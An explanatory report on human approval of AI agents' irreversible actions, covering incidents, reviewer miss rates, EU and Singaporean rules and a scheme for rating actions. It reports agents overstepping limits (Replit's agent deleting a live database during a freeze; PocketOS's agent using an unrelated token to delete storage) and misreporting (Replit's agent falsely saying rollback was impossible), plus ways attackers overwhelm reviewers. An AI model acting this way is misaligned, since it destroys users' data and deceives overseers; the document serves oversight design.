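# Judging whether human oversight of AI agents is adequate when their actions cannot be undone

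## Agents, irreversible actions and human approval

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps and carry them out with tools, such as a payment system, an email account or a command line. Its mistakes may delete a database or send money to the wrong account, whereas a chatbot's mistakes only produce wrong text. Organisations that give agents these powers usually have a person, the reviewer, approve, change or reject the riskiest steps before they run. Vendors build approval prompts into their products, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of some systems. But having a reviewer does not guarantee that a harmful step will be stopped, which matters most when nobody can undo the step.

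### From a goal to an action

Take an agent in an accounts department whose task is to settle a supplier's overdue invoices. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software-security foundation, lists planning, memory and tool use among the core capabilities of such a system. In operation they fit together like this:

1. A person states the goal in ordinary language.
2. The language model splits the goal into smaller tasks: find the invoices, check which remain unpaid, pay them.
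3. The model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and its inputs, for example "pay", an account number and an amount.
4. The program around the model runs the call, with whatever passwords and permissions the organisation has given the agent.
5. The result goes back to the model, which revises its plan and writes the next call.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the work is finished. The model only produces text, and nothing happens in the outside world before step 4. An approval step belongs just before step 4, where the program holds the call, shows it to a reviewer and runs it only if the reviewer approves. Sending a call to a reviewer is usually called escalation. An organisation will normally escalate calls that may do harm, such as paying an invoice, and let harmless ones run, such as reading it.

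The program has to pause for human approval before it runs a call the model has written. If "ask before you change anything" appears only in the model's instructions, it is just more text for the model to process, and the model may write the call without asking.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds applications from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that Lemkin's instructions required human approval before any further action. The agent ran commands on the live database anyway and deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. No request for approval reached a human, so the loss was not caused by a reviewer's mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic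 separation of test and live databases, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Each of these changes what the software permits or can restore, and none depends on the model following instructions more faithfully.

The agent's message calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", which news coverage emphasised, deserves little weight as an explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, and this agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried, and recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes.

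### What makes an action irreversible

Some actions are irreversible because they destroy something that cannot be restored, as when an agent deletes a database that has no backup. Tom's Hardware described such a loss in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, reporting that an agent with access to the production server erased months of work. The same delete command can be reversible or irreversible, depending on whether a backup exists.

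Other actions are hard to undo because people outside the organisation have already acted on them or learned something from them. The recipient of a payment may have spent it, the other party to a contract may have turned away other customers, and the reader of an email knows what it said. Restoring its own systems does not reverse these effects, so the organisation needs the cooperation of people who may have no reason to help.

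Correcting an agent's mistake may also fail to undo physical or legal harm. If an agent opens the wrong valve in a plant and closes it a second later, a technician standing beside it may already have been burned. If an agent withdraws a legal claim on the last day for filing, the claim may be permanently lost even if someone spots the error quickly.

Few actions are completely irreversible. More often someone can repair the damage, and the practical question is how much money the repair will cost and how many hours it will take. On 26 February 2026, an agent's command deleted the live database and automated backups of Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club. One table held 1,943,200 rows of student answers. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he bought a higher tier of support from Amazon's cloud business, which added about 10% to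 his bill, and that Amazon found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

An irreversible action is one whose effects cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost or delay the organisation cannot accept. The same command can therefore be irreversible in one place and not in another. A course site can survive a day offline, but a hospital that lost its medication records for a day might not regard them as usefully recoverable.

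People also misjudge whether an action can be undone. Lemkin at first believed his data were gone, but he was able to restore them. Grigorev told an interviewer for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he was calm at first because he knew a backup ran every night. He had not realized that deleting the database would also delete the backups.

### Before, during and after

A person can oversee an agent before, during or after an action. With prior approval, the agent waits for a decision before it acts. With live supervision, somebody watches the agent act and can halt it. With later review, somebody reads the logs or inspects the result.

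Reviewing an agent's action afterwards cannot prevent irreversible harm, because the action has already taken effect and no acceptable repair is available. Later review can still stop the agent from repeating the action and reveal small errors that people can still fix. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who check only an agent's finished output miss errors even when there would have been time to correct them.

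A person supervising an agent live can save only what the agent has not yet touched when they stop it. That can be a lot if the agent works slowly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted files at an average of about 466 a second. At that rate, a supervisor who needed 15 seconds to notice, understand and press stop would have lost about 7,000 files. If a single command does all the damage, the supervisor may have no time to step in.

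Of the three, then, only requiring approval beforehand can prevent an irreversible harm entirely, and only if the reviewer rejects the action.

### A deletion that a person let through

Grigorev's case shows how a competent person can approve a destructive action. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small mistake in setting up a new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and started to build it again.

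Grigorev stopped the run partway when he noticed that the list of new resources was far too long. He later recalled seeing about a hundred, where he had expected five or six. His live supervision had worked, though the run had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to delete only those and meanwhile fetched an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, so Terraform's record now covered the live course platform. Grigorev did not see the change.

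The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the state file, instead of deleting items one by one. It said this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev writes that this "looked logical", and he let the agent run the command.

He had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so he gave his consent in conversation rather than through a formal approval step. In his own post, he says he did not stop the command, while Rootly lists his approval among the causes. In both accounts, his judgement was the last check. A prompt showing only "terraform destroy" would probably have changed nothing, because he agreed with the command but could not see what it now applied to. A list of the resources about to be deleted might well have saved the database, since a list that was too long had made him stop earlier that evening.

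### Why reviewers say yes

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can take effect from the first request. A fluent proposal with a sensible reason is easy to accept. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, attributed what happened to his own over-reliance on the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers, much like Grigorev, assumed that an agent's stated plan was a reliable guide to what it would do.

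Approval fatigue is the gradual loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, most of them harmless. As approvals keep turning out well, the reviewer gives each new request less thought and eventually approves them just so the work can continue. An attacker can also cause this deliberately, a threat that OWASP lists as "Overwhelming Human in the Loop".

Harmful requests are also hard for even an honest and rested reviewer to catch because they are rare. The best evidence on the effect of rarity comes from visual search. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of them. When one image in ten did, they missed 16%, and at one in a hundred they missed 30%. (Wolfe's later review, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives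 the lowest rate as 2% of images, while other papers citing the experiment give 1%.) False alarms fell as misses rose. People who seldom find anything start to demand more evidence before they report a find.

Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The same review describes a test in which radiologists read 100 mammography cases, half of them with cancer. When the researchers spread those cases over several months of the ordinary hospital workload, where cancer is rare, the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate when half the cases had cancer. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%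 of the time.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether their thoughts had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for the larger part of the effect. The result relies on self-reports, and it comes from a tedious task of 1,420 trials, although reviewing a queue of approval requests can also be tedious.

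Simple remedies have a poor record. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that left the effect in place, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on the parts of the image the searcher had not yet looked at. Their own method, mixing in extra targets followed by feedback, helped mainly when those targets resembled the real ones. Some laboratory misses are hasty key presses that people catch when they can correct their last answer, but someone who approves an irreversible action has no chance to correct it.

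All of these experiments used pictures, and an approval request is mostly text, so it would be a mistake to apply the 30% figure to a finance clerk or a systems engineer. But the effect has gone in the same direction in students, radiologists and airport screeners, and there is no obvious reason why people who approve an agent's actions should be exempt.

Because harmful requests are rare, it is also hard to tell from approval records alone whether a reviewer stops them. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time, and the log still has a name, time and decision for every action. A careful reviewer who stops the one harmful request leaves a log that differs by a single line. The two reviewers differ in their catch rate, the share of harmful requests they stop. An ordinary approval log doesn't show this rate because nobody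 has marked which requests were harmful.

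## What laws and published frameworks require

None of the main laws and frameworks on AI oversight sets a minimum catch rate for reviewers. However, several require things that are hard to show without measuring that rate, such as "effective" oversight or an acceptable remaining risk.

The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are binding law in the European Union, and each covers only some uses of agents. A framework from Singapore's government and a guide from six national cybersecurity agencies deal specifically with agents and would suit almost any deployment, but they are only advice.

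### Which agents the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its rules on human oversight only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit, marking exams or examining asylum claims. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. This second route applies only if the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

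So whether the Act covers an agent depends on its use. Paying suppliers' invoices is not an Annex III use, so the high-risk rules do not apply to an accounts agent, however large its payments. If the company also has that agent rank job applicants, the agent becomes high-risk without any change to the model. In most companies, an agent that can delete a live database is outside the high-risk rules. Whether an action can be undone matters only indirectly, in that the European Commission must consider it when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III.

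The Act does not classify a system as high-risk because it is autonomous, though autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs. A client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), is therefore misleading when it lists "high-autonomy agents" among the systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes that bodies assessing products use to declare what they are competent to assess. The code does not affect which systems are high-risk.

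Agents that run infrastructure are harder to classify. Annex III covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the amended rules, software that serves solely to improve efficiency, automate work or assist users is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The rules therefore cover an agent that schedules a waterworks' pumps to save electricity if a bad schedule could let untreated water through, but not if it would only waste money. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying systems, which are the first place to look in a borderline case.

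Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk task becomes the provider of the resulting system under Article 25, even if it didn't mean to. The original vendor must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An organisation that ignores such a term may have to discover the agent's failure modes itself before it can design oversight around them.

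The Act's most relevant duty for the reviewer of an ordinary business agent is Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Since the amendment, organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, so a company can comply even if its reviewer would not recognise a destructive command.

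### When the high-risk rules begin

The EU's oversight rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the EU postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), members approved the change on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of publication and 27 July as the date of entry into force. Compliance guides from before that summer may still give the old date.

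Articles 14 and 26, which contain the main oversight duties, now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as recruitment or credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems in or forming Annex I products, such as medical devices

The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not change the wording of either article.

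High-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Vendors often replace the language model inside an agent, so many organisations will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change.

For Annex I products, the Commission can limit the application of Article 14 and other provisions where a product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

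### What the provider must build

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds some of these measures into the product and identifies others for the deployer to put in place.

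The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

For an irreversible action, the most important ability is being able not to use the output, which for an agent means rejecting a tool call. Article 14 does not mention approval steps, but a provider would find it difficult to argue that people can effectively oversee an agent unless it waits for approval before actions that could cause irreversible harm or cannot take them.

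The Act requires only that reviewers can remain aware of automation bias, and a reviewer who is well aware of it may still approve a fluent, plausible and wrong proposal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes it as an open problem to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias and when they understand a system well enough. The paper also cites GDPR research suggesting that human oversight requirements are particularly hard to put into practice and test.

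Article 14(5) of the Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a camera feed with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight* says this is the only place where the Act prescribes a specific number of people, and that a second person who merely countersigns does not satisfy the requirement. EU or national law may waive the rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

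Article 14(5) sets how many people must check a match without specifying how many errors they must catch. A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If each misses one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same false match one time in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the same blurred photograph misleads them both, the pair may miss as many as one in five, which is no better than one reviewer.

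Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, comes closer to setting an error threshold. Providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act leaves the values to them. Article 9 does not mention the reviewer's catch rate, but a provider that relies on a reviewer to reduce risk has to assume one. If an agent proposes 50 harmful actions a year, a reviewer who stops 90% of them lets 5 through, while one who stops half lets 25 through. A provider cannot sensibly call the remaining risk acceptable without knowing which catch rate is closer to the real one.

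### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

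The Act does not define these words in detail, but an organisation can still use them to check its own approval step. A junior clerk who would get into trouble for holding up a payment run arguably lacks authority, and an engineer who must clear several hundred requests between other tasks arguably lacks support, even if both have completed every training course. The Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so it sets no maximum workload or minimum time per decision.

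The evidence that the Act calls for is mostly documentary:

- The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs, and its instructions for use must describe them.
- The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each result.
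- Public bodies and some private deployers, including those that score people's credit, must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and describe how they will carry out human oversight.

The amendment lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment for that last document. An inspector could learn from these records who the reviewer was, what training and powers they had and what they decided, but not how many harmful actions they would miss.

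Official guidance may become more specific before the rules apply. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and the European Parliament and Council added Article 26 to that task. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has already published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. For now, an organisation that wants to prepare has to decide for itself what effective oversight would mean in its own case.

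### Decisions about individual people

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so the postponement of the AI Act does not delay its requirements. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must respect this right.

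An agent can make a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR when it refuses someone a loan or cancels their insurance, but normally not when it pays a company's invoice. When Grigorev's agent accidentally deleted the course database, it made no decision about any student, so the GDPR's rules on security and data breaches are more relevant to that loss than Article 22.

An organisation may take fully automated decisions of this kind if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The human may therefore get involved only after the decision has taken effect. This protects a customer whose account was wrongly closed, because the company can reopen it, but it does much less for an applicant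 who lost a house while a loan refusal stood.

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so it does not apply if a person is genuinely involved before the decision. This gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer for appearance's sake. The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be meaningful, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also advise organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

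By that standard, a reviewer who sees only an agent's recommendation and an "approve" button is probably not enough, because they can't consider data that the screen doesn't show.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a lender that received the score refused the person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

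The judgment concerned two separate companies, and the Court did not set a test for a reviewer in the same organisation as the agent. Its reasoning still creates a legal risk for approval steps. If a reviewer nearly always adopts an agent's loan recommendations, a court may ask whether the agent's recommendation was the real decision. The Court did not say what percentage counts as "draws strongly". A high approval rate cannot settle the question alone, since a careful reviewer of a reliable agent will also approve most of its recommendations.

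The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The paper is technical guidance and does not change the law. It finds that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic. The experiments on rare targets support that view.

### Singapore's framework for agents

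The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Version 1.5 appeared on 20 May 2026, was updated on 5 June, and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies.

The framework has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls and helping end users act responsibly. Approval steps come under accountability. By that stage, the organisation should have decided whether an agent suits the task and restricted its tools and permissions. The reviewer then handles only the dangerous actions the agent still needs to be able to take.

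IMDA recommends human approval for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the agent's task
- anything above a limit the user has set, such as purchases over a certain amount

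Unlike the AI Act, the framework treats irreversibility alone as a reason to involve a person. It clearly covers the accounts agent and the database agent, which the Act's high-risk rules mostly leave out.

X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of the framework's case studies, keeps human approval at shortlisting and final selection. It also trains users to notice candidates its agents are likely to misjudge, such as people with unusual career paths. These practices follow the framework's advice and are optional in Singapore. In the EU, selecting applicants is an Annex III use, so a comparable new system would need human oversight by law from December 2027.

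IMDA addresses the possibility that a reviewer stops paying attention more directly than the EU legislators do. It advises organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight is still effective, and suggests override rates and response times as indicators, but gives no target for either. It also says reviewers should know how agents commonly fail and be expert enough to judge what they are approving. If no reviewer can be reached, it says the system should refuse the action by default.

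Under the framework, an organisation should also test before deployment that the agent sends actions for approval when the rules require it, and should try forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. IMDA prefers approval steps that the software enforces to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget", as Lemkin's agent did.

In another case study, the accounting firm PwC Singapore makes reviewers only partly responsible for an agent system that drafts reports. Staff who use the drafts check and approve them, the developers maintain the technical restrictions, and a risk team advises on controls. A named owner of the use case is accountable for whether appropriate human oversight exists. This division makes it harder for an organisation that overloads its reviewers to blame them for what they miss.

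Some risk always remains after every precaution, and IMDA says the organisation must decide for itself whether that risk is tolerable. Dayos, a software company in the case studies, judged some IT changes too risky to give to an agent even with approval.

### Who decides which actions need approval

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises that a system's designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate published the guide on 1 May 2026 with two American agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

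A scenario in the guide shows why. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it. If the agent had to decide what was risky, it would probably have seen the request as routine housekeeping. The agencies recommend a fixed rule that holds every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. That rule would have stopped the deletion, however innocent the request sounded.

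The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. This fits with the rule on who decides, as long as the agent cannot skip any approval request that the rules require. It may only add requests, for example by asking about a payment that the rules would let through.

The guide recommends that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that no agent carry out a high-impact action without prior approval. Its examples are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. For high-stakes actions, it recommends that several agents agree and that a human also approve.

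The guide's advice to have a person approve high-impact actions seems to conflict with its recommendation to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, since a reviewer should then rarely see a high-impact action. Approval is probably meant as a backstop, because the agencies also want controls that stop an agent cleared for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities without a person's involvement. The Australian Signals Directorate repeated both pieces of advice on 11 August 2026, after an incident that it linked to agents finding unintended shortcuts. It told individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a person review, approve and monitor what the agents do.

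As evidence, the agencies recommend comprehensive logs, regular security tests and checks on whether an agent can get around safeguards such as human approval. They do not recommend testing whether the reviewer notices a harmful request. The guide's scenarios show that logs cannot replace such a test. In one, an attacker takes over a tool used by a purchasing agent, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit trail looks legitimate because everything happened under the agent's trusted identity.

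The guide is voluntary, but it may gain legal force through contracts. Crowell & Moring point out that the US Department of Defense plans mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress told the department to draw on existing reference documents as far as feasible. The agencies' advice might therefore become a condition of selling AI to the US government.

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls on organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. A written procedure alone would not satisfy this, because the framework also calls for assessment. NIST expressly declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

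### The requirements side by side

Apart from the two-person rule for biometric identification, these texts describe good oversight in words and leave the figures to the organisation. This is reasonable, because a miss rate that is harmless for meeting invitations could be ruinous for bank transfers. An organisation therefore has to set its own acceptable miss rate for each kind of action and be ready to defend it.

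| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers human oversight | What makes it sufficient | Number set | Evidence expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A use in Annex III or a product under Annex I | People can understand, interpret, override and stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias | Two people for remote biometric identification; no catch rate | Technical documentation, instructions for use, test results |
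| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of the same systems, from the same dates | Use of a high-risk system | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | None for oversight; logs kept at least six months | Logs; for some deployers, a fundamental rights assessment |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Controllers of personal data, since 2018 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Meaningful involvement by someone able to change the decision | None | Record of the degree and stage of human involvement |
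| IMDA's framework | Nobody; advice to organisations that deploy agents | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and limits set by users | Trained, expert reviewers and regular audits of oversight | None | Audits, override rates, response times, tests before deployment |
| Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | Nobody; advice to government, critical infrastructure and industry | High-impact actions and those that are hard to reverse, as designers or operators decide | Approval before the action, with clear responsibility for errors | None | Risk assessments, logs, tests of whether agents can bypass approval |
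| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; advice to any organisation | No fixed trigger | Defined, assessed and documented oversight processes | None | Documentation and assessment of those processes |

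## Sorting an agent's actions by harm and reversibility

An organisation needs to know which actions its agent can take before it can set an acceptable miss rate for each kind. It starts by listing the actions, rating each one, and deciding which the agent may take alone. This work comes before any approval step because a reviewer should see only a small share of what the agent does, and the agent should be unable to take some actions at all.

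### Listing what the permissions allow

The list has to cover everything the agent's permissions allow, including actions that nobody intends it to take. PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes one such action in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. In April 2026, a coding agent at the company, which makes booking software for car rental firms, hit a login problem during routine work in a test environment. The agent looked for another way in and found an API token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete storage volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database, which took nine seconds.

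A list based on the agent's purpose would have contained code edits and test runs. Volume deletion would have appeared only if someone had checked what every token on the machine could do. In practice the work goes like this:

1. Find every credential the agent can reach, including those in files and those it inherits from the person who started it. OWASP warns that agents can pick up excessive permissions from a user's session.
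2. For each credential, list every operation it permits.
3. Split an operation where its effect depends on the target or the amount. Emailing one customer and emailing all of them are separate entries.
4. Remove the permissions the agent doesn't need, and rate what remains.

Removing a permission is usually the easiest safeguard. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's tendency to misbehave depends on its language model, but whether that misbehavior causes harm depends on the tools available to it.

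Permission to run any command on a computer covers everything the account can do, so no single rating fits all of it. The organisation can rate the permission by the worst action it allows or replace it with a list of narrow commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which an automated check replaces most approval prompts. When the mode starts, the software drops any standing permission for unrestricted commands, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise run without being checked.

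Tool makers often label their tools as "read-only" or "destructive", which helps with sorting an agent's actions but is not enough to complete the list. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared such labels with their own ratings for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. Their ratings were drafts, so the mismatch does not prove the labels wrong. But the labels leave out who could undo an action, what that would take, and how long it would remain possible.

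### Rating harm, reversibility and reviewability

For each action, someone who knows the systems then estimates the worst credible harm, which is the worst that a plausible mistake or attack could cause. Rating the usual result would understate the potential harm, since a delete command, for example, usually removes the right thing. A three-point scale is enough: 1 for a nuisance, 2 for a significant but contained problem and 3 for serious damage to the organisation or other people. The rater should assume that nobody undoes the damage, because the reversibility score covers that separately.

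Reversibility can also be scored on a three-point scale. An action scores 1 if the organisation can restore everything itself within an acceptable time, 2 if it can restore only part or only at a noticeable cost, and 3 if the action is irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, similarly treats an action as irreversible when no remedy exists or the remedy's cost is prohibitive.

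Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for a complete undo. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The deletion of Grigorev's course database failed the second condition because only Amazon could reach the surviving copy.

The delay includes the time taken to notice the mistake. Suppose an online shop can tolerate four hours of disruption and can restore a database table in 30 minutes. If the table holds current orders, staff will notice its loss almost at once, and the shop will recover in time. If it holds tax records used only for a quarterly report, the loss may go unnoticed for ten weeks. The shop keeps backups for 30 days, so those containing the table will be gone by then. Deleting the tax table therefore scores 3, even though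 the restore procedure is the same.

The last judgement is whether a competent person could tell a harmful request from a harmless one in the time available, using the information the system can show. Most people can judge a short email to a customer, but hardly anyone can judge several thousand lines of changed network settings in two minutes. If reviewers are asked to do so, their approval won't reflect a real decision.

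### Four groups

Adding the harm and reversibility scores gives a simple rule:

- 2: the agent runs the action freely.
- 3 or 4: the agent runs it, and someone audits a sample later.
- 5 or 6: the agent needs approval, provided a person could judge the request.
- 5 or 6 where no person could judge it: the agent may not do it.

The sum is only a way to sort actions, so a cautious organisation could require approval for any action with a sum of 4 or more. It may also forbid an action that a reviewer could judge, if the agent has little need for it. An unrated action should stay blocked until somebody rates it.

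Waghmare and Sufi sort actions by reversibility alone because they think severity is a separate question that needs its own limits. Their five classes run from actions with no effect, which the agent may take by itself, to irreversible ones, which it may never take on its own authority. Any message to an outsider falls into the strictest class, since nobody can make the recipient forget it. A shop that followed this literally would need a person to approve every shipping notification. If harm is added to the score, that email gets 1 + 3 = 4 and is audited later instead.

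The approval group should be small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's customers and found that only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, so nearly all of that involvement concerned reversible actions. These percentages are rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and could not see the customers' whole systems.

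### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

The most detailed public example, which IMDA includes in its framework, is from Dayos, the software company that does not let its agent make some IT changes. Dayos replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and says this saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent reads every internal IT request, works out how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

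Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions. How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong? Can anyone undo the action? Is it realistic for a person to review each step? The scores put each type into a tier:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
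| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix; a qualified engineer must approve it |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Out of every 1,000 tickets, engineers approve about 300, handle 100 themselves and see the other 600 only if an audit selects them. For these audits, the agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was. Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions as safeguards improve.

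Tier 1 is the weak point because an impostor who asks for a password reset also gets to confirm the agent's proposal. Dayos can cancel the new password after an audit, but it cannot take back what the impostor read in the meantime. The same applies to a request for access to confidential files. Splitting these tickets by system and sending the sensitive ones to an engineer would be safer. IMDA reports no error rates for any tier, so outsiders cannot check whether Dayos drew the boundaries in the right places.

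### Making an action reversible first

Before sending an action to a reviewer, an organisation should check whether it can lower the action's reversibility score. A good undo works even when the reviewer would have missed the mistake, but it has to be ready beforehand. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an action counts as restorable only if the software confirms, before the action runs, that it has saved the earlier state.

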